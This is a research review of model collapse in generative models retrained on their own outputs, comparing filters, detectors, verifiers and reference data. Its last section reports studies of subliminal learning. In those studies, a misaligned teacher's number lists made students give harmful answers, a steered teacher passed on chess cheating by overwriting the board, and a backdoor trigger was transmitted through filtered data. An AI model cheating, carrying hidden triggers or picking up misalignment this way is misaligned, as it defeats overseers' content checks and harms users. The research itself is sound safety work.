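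More picking by users raises the average reward when there is one model, but can lower it when there are two. The paper's worked example has a caption model and an image model, each reduced to two numbers. The caption model's reward is its first number. User-picked captions push that model in the direction (1, −1), which would by itself raise the reward. But each model also changes in response to the other's outputs, and after all these changes the stable point has moved in the direction (−0.5, −2.5), which lowers the reward. The example is flawed because retraining would never reach this stable point. With the numbers chosen, each full cycle of updates multiplies part of any deviation from it by about −1.64, so the models would swing further and further away.

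The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence because the models did settle. One generator's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Adding 2,000 user-picked pictures per round to the warm generator's 8,000 training pictures raised its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, but lowered it in a setting where more did. The drop is understandable because some of the added pictures came from the cool generator and conflicted with the warm users' taste, and adding them also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%.

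*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also lets users' preferences change, moving them slightly towards the model's average output after each round. Without reference data, any single item can permanently dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage, because the model produces more of it and users come to like it more. In the CIFAR-10 test, a generator whose users initially preferred aeroplanes went from about 10% aeroplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round, so ordinary selection probably accounts for most of this result.

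With 90% reference data, both runs stayed close to equal proportions. The paper also proves that the process leads to a single outcome when the synthetic share is small enough, but at the strength of preference used in the experiment, the proof covers only synthetic shares below about one in ten billion. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence than the theorem does that practical amounts of reference data help.

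Wei and colleagues also ask which reference data to collect, given that some kinds cost more than others. They wanted each of four classes, out of ten, to keep at least 8% of the output. A mixture with 50% reference data, spread evenly over the ten classes, left all four below 8% after 20 rounds. A mixture with 33% reference data, weighted towards the four classes, kept them all above 8% and cost only 7% more. An even mixture with 80% reference data also worked, but cost about 50% more than the weighted one. If a developer knows what a filter tends to remove, adding more reference data of that kind may be the cheapest protection.

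### Loops that stay stable without a filter

A loop can also avoid collapse without a filter, according to other results. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model that starts close to the best achievable one stays close if synthetic data makes up less than about a third of each generation's training data. Ferbach and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, extended this to any share of synthetic data if the best achievable model is close enough to the real distribution. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) finds that success depends on both the model's architecture and the proportion of real data. In a network of models, a model collapses only if a chain of training data connects it to an unstable source, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*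 (2026). A model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if that other model is stable.

In the preprint *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper in 2026. In an article of the same title for the physics institute ICTP, Foffano quotes Marsili as saying that "a single new data point is enough to prevent model collapse". King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* repeats this claim.

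For example, suppose a model estimates the probability that a coin lands heads, generates M flips at that probability, re-estimates from those flips, and repeats. On average, each new estimate equals the previous one. But the estimate changes randomly, and once it reaches 0 or 1 it stays there, because the model then generates only tails or only heads. The probability of ending at all heads equals the initial estimate. Jangjoo and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, leads to this kind of collapse throughout the exponential families when a model trains only on its own data.

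If every round also includes one flip of the real coin, the estimate can no longer get stuck, because a real head will eventually turn up among the tails. This works however large M is, even though one real flip in a million has no noticeable effect on a single round. Regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, can also prevent collapse, though not in every model. In the paper's example with a Poisson distribution, outside data prevented collapse but a regularising prior did not.

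Preventing collapse in this sense is a low standard. If the real coin is fair, the paper's formula implies that with one real flip per round, the long-run estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 real flips per round, it usually stays within 0.07 of one half. Estimates are less reliable for rare outcomes. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 1%, the model's own samples are very numerous, and each round includes one outside observation. The model's estimate will be below 0.01% about 85% of the time. One outside observation per round keeps the outcome from disappearing permanently, but a developer who wants to keep rare content needs many more. Jangjoo and colleagues also warn that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the models in their study.

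### Random errors and systematic ones

The stability results and the collapse results are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of error. Without a filter, the errors in the simplest models are random. One generation may overestimate something that the next underestimates, so the total error grows slowly. In the coin model, ten rounds of 10,000 flips remove only 0.1% of the variance on average. A filter shifts the data in the same direction every round. The dialect in the first example loses 39% of its share in ten rounds, and a larger corpus would not reduce that loss.

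The same difference explains why accumulating data protects against random errors but not against errors in a constant direction. When generation t joins the pool, it makes up 1/t of the data, so a random error in it moves the overall estimate by only 1/t as much as it would alone and adds variance proportional to 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is at most π²/6, or about 1.64, which is why Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory gives a fixed limit on the error however many generations follow. Errors in a constant direction add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. This sum grows slowly, reaching 2.9 after ten generations and 7.5 after a thousand, but it eventually brings a filtered pool all the way to the filter's target.

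*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds a similar gap for the replace design, where each generation trains only on the previous one's outputs. The remedy there is to generate more data each round. If the errors are only random, it is enough for the sample to grow somewhat faster than t, the generation number. In the paper's example of an estimator with a systematic error that shrinks as the sample grows, growth between t and t² is too slow, but growth somewhat faster than t² keeps the final model accurate. Extra data would not help against a filter whose bias is the same at every sample size.

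Reference data counteracts both kinds of error, but only if its share of the training data does not shrink. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* distinguishes loops that receive fresh outside data every round from loops whose outside data is fixed at the start and shrinks as a proportion. Ferbach and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all prove their guarantees for a constant share, while Qiao and colleagues' theorem covers a shrinking one. A developer who keeps all the original data while accumulating filtered output would therefore have to repeat the original data more often as the pool grows to maintain its influence.

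All of these guarantees also assume that the reference data bypasses the filter. This is true of a verifier that checks only synthetic answers, but not of an origin detector that processes a whole web crawl, including the human writing in it. In the dialect example with half reference data, filtering everything lowers the final share only from 9.5% to 9.1%. But if the detector rejects all writing of a certain kind, that kind disappears completely, because the filtered reference data no longer contains any of it.

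## Experiments that remove or down-weight machine-written text

Reference data protects a loop in theory, but a developer working from a web crawl can't tell which pages are reference data. Drayson and colleagues tested how much an origin detector helps here. They pooled human and machine text and used only the detector's scores to choose the next model's training data.

### A loop with unlabelled text

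The experiment uses WikiText-2, the collection of Wikipedia text used in Shumailov and colleagues' study, cut into blocks of 512 tokens. A model generates a new second half for each block from the first half, and the next model trains on these continuations. Every generation starts from the same pre-trained model and makes one pass through the new data. The loop runs for nine generations after the first model. The researchers tested GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and three sizes of SmolLM2, Hugging Face's family of small models (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters).

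The first runs of the loop used no human continuations, and the damage depended heavily on the sampling method. Pure sampling picks each token with the probability the model gives it, while top-k sampling considers only the likeliest tokens, here the top 50. GPT-2's perplexity on real articles doubled from 29 to 59 under pure sampling and rose to 48 under top-k. For the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, pure sampling caused the smallest rise, from 13.4 to 14.8. Perplexity rose to 19.0 under top-k and to 23.7 with a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours likely tokens.

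The texts also deteriorated in opposite ways. Drayson and colleagues used a diversity score that falls when a text repeats short sequences of words, and human text scored 89. SmolLM2's score at temperature 0.9 fell from 83 to 24. GPT-2's score under pure sampling rose to almost 100 because its text had become incoherent, so a high score doesn't prove that text is good. GPT-2's later outputs under pure sampling also became less predictable to a model trained on human text, so a detector that looks for unusually predictable text would probably miss many of them.

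The researchers then added human continuations to the pool. Human text made up half of the pool in one version and a third in another. A last version had equal parts of human text, text from the latest model and text from earlier generations. These mixes prevented most of the damage even without the filter. In the three-part mix, with top-k sampling and no filter, GPT-2's perplexity ended at 31.3 instead of 48.4, which left only about two points for the filter to recover.

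Accumulating old data protected the models of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but including text from earlier generations made little difference for Drayson and colleagues, who point out that their training sets had a fixed size. Kazdan and colleagues likewise saw slow degradation when each generation trained on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data.

### From a score to a training set

The detector is a version of ModernBERT, a 150-million-parameter language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It was fine-tuned on MAGE, a collection of about 154,000 human texts and 294,000 texts from 27 language models. Its AUC, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, was 0.986 on held-out texts of the same kinds. The AUC was 0.943 on texts from four new subject areas, where the machine texts came from GPT-4, a generator not included in the training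 data.

Drayson and colleagues calibrate the detector's estimated probability of machine origin, q, give each text in the pool a weight proportional to

(1−q)^b

and draw texts at random in proportion to these weights until the new training set is 1.5 times the size of the pool. A text can be drawn more than once, up to a cap. The cap is ten for the two smallest models, five for the 360-million model and three for the largest. The exponent b is 10 for all except the largest, where it is 1. The researchers picked both settings by checking which values worked best on human validation text after one generation.

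With b set to 1, this method can correct the mix of subjects in a corpus even where the detector can't distinguish human text from machine text. Suppose a pool contains 400 texts about chess, of which people wrote 100. A well-calibrated detector that can't distinguish them scores all 400 at 0.75. Each then has a weight of 0.25, so together they count as much as 100 texts that are certainly human. The new training set has the right amount of chess, although machines wrote three-quarters of the chess texts. A filter that dropped everything scored above 0.5 would have removed all the chess texts.

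More generally, if the detector is calibrated for the pool, weighting by 1−q restores the proportions found in the human-written text. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* applies the same correction to a generator's output instead of a whole pool.

Raising the exponent b to 10 removes this property. A text scored at 0.25 has three times the weight of a chess text when b is 1, but 59,049 times the weight when b is 10, which excludes chess almost as completely as a cut-off would. For three of the four models, the "soft" weighting therefore works much like a cut-off. The researchers raised the exponent because machine text made up 71% of the detector's training data, which led it to score human text too high. The best cut-off for separating human from machine text was 0.87.

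The first detector also failed on SmolLM2. For the 360-million-parameter model, it classified only 60% of texts correctly under top-k sampling and 40% at temperature 0.9, which is worse than chance. Drayson and colleagues trained a replacement on MAGE plus part of RAID, a dataset with eleven generators, several sampling methods and deliberately disguised text. They could detect the failure because they knew whether a person or a model had written each text. A developer filtering a web crawl would not have that information and might keep using the detector.

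### Results

The table compares the last generation with and without the weighting, when half of the pool is human-written. Lower perplexity is better, and the final column shows how closely the generated texts as a group resemble human ones.

| Model | Sampling method | Perplexity | Diversity | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | Top-k | −4.5% | +3.6% | +1.4% |
| GPT-2, 124M | Pure | −25.7% | −0.7% | +16.4% |
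| SmolLM2, 135M | Top-k | −4.2% | +10.0% | +13.1% |
| SmolLM2, 360M | Top-k | −3.1% | +6.2% | +10.6% |
| SmolLM2, 360M | Temperature 0.9 | −2.2% | +8.6% | +14.0% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | Top-k | −0.9% | +3.4% | +8.5% |

Most of the gains in perplexity are small because the human half of the pool had already limited the damage. In the three-part mix, GPT-2 ended at 31.3 without the filter and 29.5 with it, close to the first model's 29.3. I wouldn't put much weight on the 25.7% improvement, which is out of line with the other results. The same model and sampling method improved by only 7.4% when a third of the pool was human, even though there should have been more damage to repair.

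The benefit also shrinks as SmolLM2 gets larger, from 4.2% to 0.9%. Larger models may suffer less from machine text, but the largest model also had the gentlest weighting and the lowest cap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the settings.

Without the filter, the machine text degraded with each generation and became easier to detect. Detection is therefore easier for a developer who starts filtering late than for one who filters from the start and has to recognise machine text that is still good.

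The loop is gentler than the web in that every generation receives the same human-written openings, so a model can't lose a subject altogether or write about something else. The experiment tests whether continuations stay good, but it provides little evidence about whether rare subjects survive.

### Why weighting beat a perfect detector

Drayson and colleagues also trained models on only the human part of the pool, as if a perfect detector had removed every machine text. In the equal mix, their weighting method did better than human-only training for both model families and all the sampling methods tested. Taken at face value, this supports the researchers' conclusion that discarding machine text loses something useful even when the filter makes no mistakes.

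However, the two methods don't train on the same amount of data. For every 100 human and 100 machine texts in the pool, a perfect detector leaves 100 training examples, while the weighting method draws 300. If all 300 were human, the model would train on each human text three times on average instead of once. Small models often keep improving with a second and third pass, so repetition alone could explain the weighting method's advantage.

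Tuning may have helped too. The researchers used human text from the same source as the test to tune the exponent and the cap, while the perfect detector had no settings to tune.

Some evidence suggests that repetition isn't the whole explanation. When a third of the pool is human, the weighting method draws 4.5 times as many examples as a perfect detector would leave, so repetition should help there too. But Drayson and colleagues report that the method beats human-only training on the equal mix, and say it needs enough human text to do so. Perhaps more machine text gets through when the pool contains more of it, and this cancels the benefit of repetition.

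The machine text may also have been useful. The equal mix contains a human and a machine continuation of the same opening, and training on two reasonable continuations could teach a model more than training on one of them twice.

A simple experiment could decide between these explanations by drawing 300 texts from the 100 human ones, with the same cap, and testing whether the weighted mixture still performs better. For now, the result is good evidence that a developer can avoid collapse without finding every machine-written text, but much weaker evidence that a developer who could find them all should keep some.

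An earlier paper, *Regurgitative Training* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), also used a classifier for AI text to choose training data. Drayson and colleagues report that it worked only with synthetic data and that selection brought performance close to that of training on human data. With no human text to select, the classifier could only favour the machine text that looked most human, so any improvement had to come from differences within the machine text. This supports the idea that some machine text is worth keeping, at least when human text is unavailable.

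### Filtering images by how recognisable they are

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, built an image filter without training it on any generated images. They described each picture using the internal activations of a diffusion model trained only on real images. Diffusion models generate a picture by removing noise step by step. From these descriptions, a small classifier learned to recognise what real images show, such as which digit someone has written. A picture's score is the classifier's confidence in that picture's label.

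The scores fell over the generations of a loop, so a low score suggests that a picture comes from a late generation. The researchers had first tried scoring whole batches by how well the activations separated the classes, but this was hardly better than random selection because each batch contained both real and synthetic pictures.

In the main experiment, real and synthetic pictures accumulated in a pool, and each generation trained on the 1,000 with the highest scores. This selected more real pictures than random choice did, and the advantage increased as the pool grew. After five generations on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, the generated pictures had a lower Fréchet Inception Distance from the real ones than with random selection. On CIFAR-10 the distance was about the same, and the individual pictures looked more realistic but covered less of the variety in the real data.

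The theory of repeated selection would predict the loss of variety on CIFAR-10. The filter always takes the top 1,000 pictures, so its threshold moves. It also scores typical pictures higher, whether they are real or synthetic, and in that respect it is closer to a quality filter than to an origin detector. For example, a real photograph of a frog from an odd angle could easily score below a bland synthetic frog.

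Training on the whole pool also kept the loop stable, so the main reason to use this filter is to save compute. By the fifth generation, keeping everything meant training a 32-million-parameter model on 5,000 faces. The filter kept each training set at 1,000 faces and required only a 65,000-parameter classifier, trained once.

### Larger corpora and newer generators

Drayson and colleagues only fine-tuned their models, because training from scratch would have cost too much. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run an origin detector over a pretraining corpus and compared models trained with and without the filter. The nearest evidence comes from *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, in which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pre-trained language models on different proportions of synthetic data and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose. Their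 result suggests that removing synthetic text from pretraining data could improve performance, but how much a real detector would help, given its mistakes and the data lost to filtering, remains untested.

The choice between weighting and removal could also depend on the size of the corpus. *Strong Model Collapse* proves, for a regression problem, that even one synthetic item in 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the WikiText-2 results, because a model trained on a small corpus is short of examples and may benefit from more even if some are slightly wrong. When the corpus is very large, another million examples add little, but a constant share of wrong ones can still limit accuracy. If the theorem carries over to language models, a developer with trillions of tokens might therefore have better reason to discard machine text than these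 experiments suggest.

The detector would also have to classify text from much better generators than those it was tested on. GPT-4, the most advanced generator named in its tests, dates from 2023, and accuracy in that test was already down to 86%, from 95% on familiar text. As generators improve, the scores of human and machine text will tend to become more similar. With an exponent of 1, a calibrated detector that can't tell them apart gives every text nearly the same weight, so the weighting has little effect, good or bad.

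With an exponent of 10, small differences in score still change a text's weight a great deal. A text scored at 0.45 gets seven times the weight of one scored at 0.55, and a human-written text whose style raises its score from 0.1 to 0.3 loses more than nine-tenths of its weight. Detectors misjudge some kinds of writers more often than others, so aggressive weighting could push those people's work out of the training data while removing very little machine text.

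## Experiments that keep only synthetic data passing a quality check

When a developer deliberately generates all the training data, the useful filter is a verifier. Feng and colleagues tested how good the verifier has to be. They started with their matrix task, where the network produced many good answers but couldn't identify them.

### Checking eigenvalues

Feng and colleagues trained a network on 200,000 solved matrices, had it solve millions of new ones, and trained fresh networks on up to 10 million of its answers. Without a verifier, even a network trained on 10 million answers, 50 times the original number of examples, was less accurate than the one that generated them. When a perfect verifier kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

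The researchers then deliberately weakened the verifier so that it also kept each wrong answer with a fixed probability. With 10 million examples, the new network began to outperform the old one when the breakdown point, the generator error rate that a verifier can tolerate in theory, reached about 0.65. By their formula, a verifier with that breakdown point can keep 54% of the wrong answers along with all the right ones. About a third of the answers in the resulting training set are right.

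Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as their theorem predicts. But the generator was wrong about 80% of the time at this tolerance, so the verifier could be worse than the theorem implies. This is probably because many of the wrong answers were near misses, whereas in the theorem a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one. The network came within 2% of the truth for 66.9% of matrices, so more than half of the answers that failed the 1% test were off by less than 2%.

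In the researchers' simulations of the two-label task, a model trained on about 10,000 items that a weak verifier had passed did better than models trained on more such items.

The benefit also depended on which network learned from the answers. The table shows accuracy at a 2% tolerance after training on a million of the generator's answers.

| Network trained | Accuracy before | First-choice answers, unfiltered | First-choice answers, correct ones only | Best of fifty candidates |
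|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh network | – | 60.5% | 72.1% | 84.0% |
| The generator itself | 66% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 74.1% |
| A stronger network | 93% | 75.6% | 82.1% | 87.3% |

Keeping only the generator's correct first-choice answers helped a fresh network but made the generator worse. This filter drops every matrix the generator gets wrong, so the generator trains only on problems it can already solve. Taking the best of fifty candidates keeps an example for every matrix and often supplies a better answer than the generator's first choice. Neither method produced data good enough to improve the stronger network, which got worse in every case.

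### Why a better summariser was a worse judge

In their second experiment, Feng and colleagues used 307,000 English news articles with professionally written summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of the articles and had it summarise all of them. They then trained new copies of Llama-2 on selected summaries and scored the results with Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one.

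An oracle that kept the summaries with the highest Rouge-1 scores worked best. A model trained on the oracle's top eighth of summaries scored higher than one trained on all the human-written summaries. But the oracle had an advantage because it selected summaries by the same score the researchers used in the final test.

The other two selectors had no access to the human summaries. One was the generator itself, and the other was a Llama-3 model that had trained on the full dataset and wrote better summaries than the generator. Each kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, meaning those it predicted best. Training on the generator's selection produced a model better than the generator, but training on Llama-3's selection worked no better than training on a random one.

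Keep rates help explain Llama-3's failure as a selector. Suppose Llama-2 writes 500 good summaries and 500 bad ones, and each selector keeps 500 in total. If Llama-2 keeps 300 good and 200 bad summaries, its keep rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and the breakdown point is 0.6. If Llama-3 keeps 250 of each, both of its keep rates are 0.5 and the breakdown point is 0.5, the same as with no filter. These numbers don't depend on how well Llama-3 writes summaries itself.

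The keep rates may differ in this way because the two models' perplexities measure different things. Llama-3's perplexity is low when a summary resembles what Llama-3 would write, but a good summary by Llama-2 may be worded differently. Llama-2's perplexity is probably lowest on easy articles, which it also tends to summarise well. Feng and colleagues likewise suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn, and that Llama-2's summaries are less correlated with Llama-3.

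The quality of real summaries varies by degree, so the researchers computed the keep rates from the scores, counting a summary that scores 0.3 as 30% good and 70% bad. The resulting breakdown points closely tracked the selectors' final performance. A developer could therefore compare selectors on a sample of articles with human summaries before training any models.

Self-selection worked here even though the network's confidence was useless in the matrix task. The matrix network chose among fifty answers to the same question, whereas Llama-2 chose which articles to keep. A model's confidence may be a good guide to which questions are easy for it but a poor guide to which of its answers to a hard question is right. The drawback of self-selection is that the next model trains on fewer hard articles.

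### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

Feng and colleagues filtered their synthetic data only once. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* tested repeated filtering on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its theory predicts that a model repeatedly retrained on filtered synthetic data ends up with the verifier's biases.

The researchers trained an image generator on only 500 real digits. Their verifier was a small network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, and its strongest version was trained on all 60,000 real images. In each round, the generator produced new digits, the verifier kept the 10% that looked most real, and the generator retrained on those. The verifier selected images separately for each of the ten numerals, because otherwise the easiest ones to draw would have dominated the retraining data.

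With the strongest verifier, the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) improved quickly and then levelled off. It reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the digits became badly distorted and lost most of their variety. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and some levelled off early or made the generator worse.

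The researchers also estimated the model's loss on real test digits, which is lower when the model assigns those digits higher probability. The loss fell for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then rose to about 111 after 50 rounds. A generator trained on all the real images had a loss of 92. Increasing the number of synthetic images by 50,000 per round instead of 5,000 made the loss fall faster at first but led to about the same final loss.

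The images kept getting sharper and cleaner while this loss rose. The verifier was probably removing unusual handwriting, since the paper reports that it rejected hard-to-draw kinds of digits more often. If a model produces only neat, typical digits, its images can look better even as it assigns a lower probability to the odd digits that people write.

The strongest verifier had also learned from 120 times as many real images as the generator, so the loop was passing information from real data to the generator. When the generator was initially trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but didn't improve on the starting model. A developer who has the 60,000 images would do better to train on them directly. Filtering is more useful when the verifier's knowledge isn't available as training data, as with unit tests or human reviewers.

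The same paper reports 15 rounds on XSUM, another collection of news articles, with the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2. An oracle compared each generated summary with the human one and kept the top eighth. Test scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering they fluctuated around the starting score. A biased verifier probably didn't cause the plateau, because the oracle and the final test used the same score. The filter may have kept selecting the same easy articles, or the small model may have reached its limit.

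### Keeping the text a model predicts badly

Some quality filters can speed up collapse. In *No Model Required* (2026), Mitchell describes an example from *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, a 2024 paper by Guo and colleagues. When they filtered synthetic text with a classifier trained to recognise grammatically acceptable sentences, diversity declined faster than before. Mitchell attributes this to the filter keeping conventional sentences and discarding inventive ones. Poems, dialogue and experimental prose would be at particular risk, since acceptable grammar isn't always their aim.

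In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) tested a filter that keeps the documents with the highest perplexity under the current model, a measure called "surplexity" in an earlier version of the paper. They argue that a model collapses when it trains repeatedly on text it already predicts well, because this makes its predictions more and more confident.

The researchers started with a pool of 15,000 human-written passages from Wikipedia, BBC news and abstracts of papers on language processing. In each of ten steps, Llama-2-7B wrote continuations for 1,000 human-written openings, and the researchers added the continuations to the pool. They then scored every document in the pool and fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 with the highest perplexity.

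Training only on machine-generated continuations reduced the model's accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages by about 23% over the ten steps. With the surprise filter, accuracy ended slightly above that of a model trained on randomly chosen human documents. The filter also did best at keeping the model's predictions from concentrating on a few tokens. Three other language models gave similar results.

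However, nearly all the documents the filter selected were human-written, even though machine-generated continuations made up about 40% of the pool by the end. In this experiment, the filter mostly detected whether a person or a model had written the text. It needed no labels, but much of its success could have come from finding human text.

A separate test gives some evidence that surprise itself matters. Gambetta and colleagues sorted 10,000 machine-generated documents into ten groups by perplexity and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B on each. The copies trained on less predictable documents made less concentrated predictions, and the same was true for human documents. But the test covered only one round, and text with many improbable tokens would probably make a model less confident even if it taught the model nothing useful.

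The filter also discards good text. It would drop a Wikipedia passage about the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which had a perplexity of 1.6, and keep an abstract about a dictionary-management tool, which scored 44.5. Fewer than 100 of the 1,000 documents selected in each step came from Wikipedia. The rest swung between news and abstracts, because training on one made it more predictable and therefore less likely to pass the next time.

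On the open web, the documents with the highest perplexity would include garbled text and random characters. Gambetta and colleagues suggest excluding these with an upper limit on perplexity, but they didn't need to test one because their pool contained no such text. The filter also takes a lot of compute, since the current model has to process the whole pool again in every round.

### Measuring repetition by match lengths

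Mitchell tested a filter that needs less compute, in a loop with no human text. The filter estimates a document's entropy rate, roughly the amount of new information per word, from how often its text repeats.

For each position in a document, the method computes a match length, which is the number of words in the shortest run starting there that hasn't appeared earlier. In "the church is old but its tower leans", every word is new, so all eight match lengths are 1. In "the church is old the church is tall", the first four match lengths are also 1. At the second "the", the match length is 4 because "the church is" has appeared before but "the church is tall" has not. The last three match lengths are 3, 2 and 1, so the total is 14, compared with 8 for the first example.

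For a document of n words, the estimated entropy rate is

n log₂(n) / (sum of the match lengths)

The first sentence gets 3 bits per word and the second gets 1.7. Mitchell applied the formula to the first 1,500 words of each document, which takes less than 10 milliseconds and requires no language model.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote two documents on each of 40 topics. A filter chose 40 of the 80 documents, the model trained on them, and the new model wrote the next 80. Mitchell ran this loop for six generations with several filters. One filter kept the documents where the model's own next-token predictions were most uncertain, a measure close to surplexity but not identical to it. The table compares the sixth generation's documents with those from a loop that chose its training documents at random.

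| Filter | Distinct three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| Compressibility with gzip | +17% | +17% | −7% |
| Model's own probabilities | +7% | +4% | −3% |

The gains from the model-probability filter weren't statistically significant. The standard deviation of its scores across documents fell from 2.17 before any training to 0.13 after one round, so the scores barely distinguished one document from another. Surplexity scores on the same documents converged similarly. This convergence may explain why a surprise filter worked for Gambetta and colleagues but not in Mitchell's experiment. Gambetta's pool always contained human documents that stood out from the model's own, while Mitchell's contained only the latest model's output.

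The entropy filter slowed the collapse but did not stop it. The documents it chose from the original model's output averaged 3.98 bits per word, and the sixth generation averaged 1.43. With random selection, the average ended at 0.79. One essay from the random loop, about kindness from strangers, alternated between two nearly identical paragraphs about a support group and a retreat until it reached the maximum document length.

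The sample is small. Mitchell's statistical tests treat the 80 final documents as independent, but a single model wrote all of them, and an unlucky selection in an early round could have affected every one. The tests show that the final models differ, but not how often the entropy filter would do best in repeated runs of the whole loop. Mitchell repeated it once with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and the filters ranked in the same order, with 2.91 bits per word for the entropy filter, 2.41 for the model-probability filter and 2.12 for random selection. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but several runs of each loop with different random seeds would be a much better test.

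A filter that kept the documents with the fewest repeated four-word sequences had no significant effect on repetition or any other measure. There may have been little repetition left to remove, because all the loops, including the random one, cut off each training document where it began to repeat four-word sequences. The result could also reflect variation from run to run.

The entropy filter preserved variety, but accuracy on the test of sensible endings still fell from 72.9% to about 65% in all three main loops. The filter assesses each document separately, so it can't detect near-duplicates, and its final documents resembled each other slightly more than those from the random loop. It did not appear to favour incoherent text. An AI judge rated its documents slightly higher for coherence and for following instructions, although the difference in coherence was small enough to be due to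 chance.

### Choosing between filters

The experiments measured only some of the losses in the next table. The others would likely result from how each filter scores an item.

| Filter | Favours | Tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Check against the true answer | Correct answers | Questions the generator rarely gets right |
| Overlap with a human summary | The reference's wording | Good summaries in other words |
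| Generator's own confidence | Easy inputs | Hard inputs |
| Real-or-generated classifier | Typical images | Unusual handwriting |
| Grammatical acceptability | Conventional sentences | Inventive phrasing |
| Surprise | Text the model predicts badly | Familiar facts and standard wording |
| Entropy rate | Documents that rarely repeat themselves | Useful repetition, as in contracts or songs |

Self-selection and surprise filtering both use perplexity to choose synthetic data, but in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues improved summaries by keeping those with the lowest perplexity, while Gambetta and colleagues preserved variety by keeping documents with the highest. The results are compatible because the experiments measured different outcomes. The first measured word overlap with human summaries after one round, and an entirely predictable summary can do well on that measure. The second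 mostly measured variety over ten rounds, which a surprising document can add to even if it is wrong.

The natural approach for a developer who needs both accuracy and variety is to check correctness first, then choose a varied set from the items that pass. A set of verified programs, for example, could include several different solutions to each problem, with more for problems that the generator seldom solves. None of these experiments tested this combination, and it would work only if enough items passed the correctness check to allow a choice among them.

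## Experiments on traits that survive the filtering of outputs

The filters described so far check an item's content for problems such as a wrong answer or a repetitive paragraph. But a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when none of those outputs shows any sign of the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and even a careful check of the content finds nothing to flag.

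### Owls in the numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation) to tell a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. In a replication reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a typical answer began "654, 823, 571, 298, 436".

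A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this removed 23% to 38% of the answers. The training set consisted of 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student was a copy of the same base model, without the system prompt.

After training, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. The figure was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), so training on numbers alone does not explain the preference. Shuffling the numbers across all the answers sharply reduced the effect, which suggests the signal lay mostly in their order. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

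Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned and also removed numbers with negative associations from its outputs. Its students still gave harmful answers. One became the headline of a news report by Hughes, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower kind of misbehaviour. They tested models on a chess game that can be won only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They made a teacher cheat by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, had it write 100,000 number sequences, and trained three students on them. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating vector.

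These students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, as well as on text. A developer who only collects outputs wouldn't have those probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. With the probabilities, 90,000 number sequences were enough for students to answer in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on others. With the text alone, a student needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

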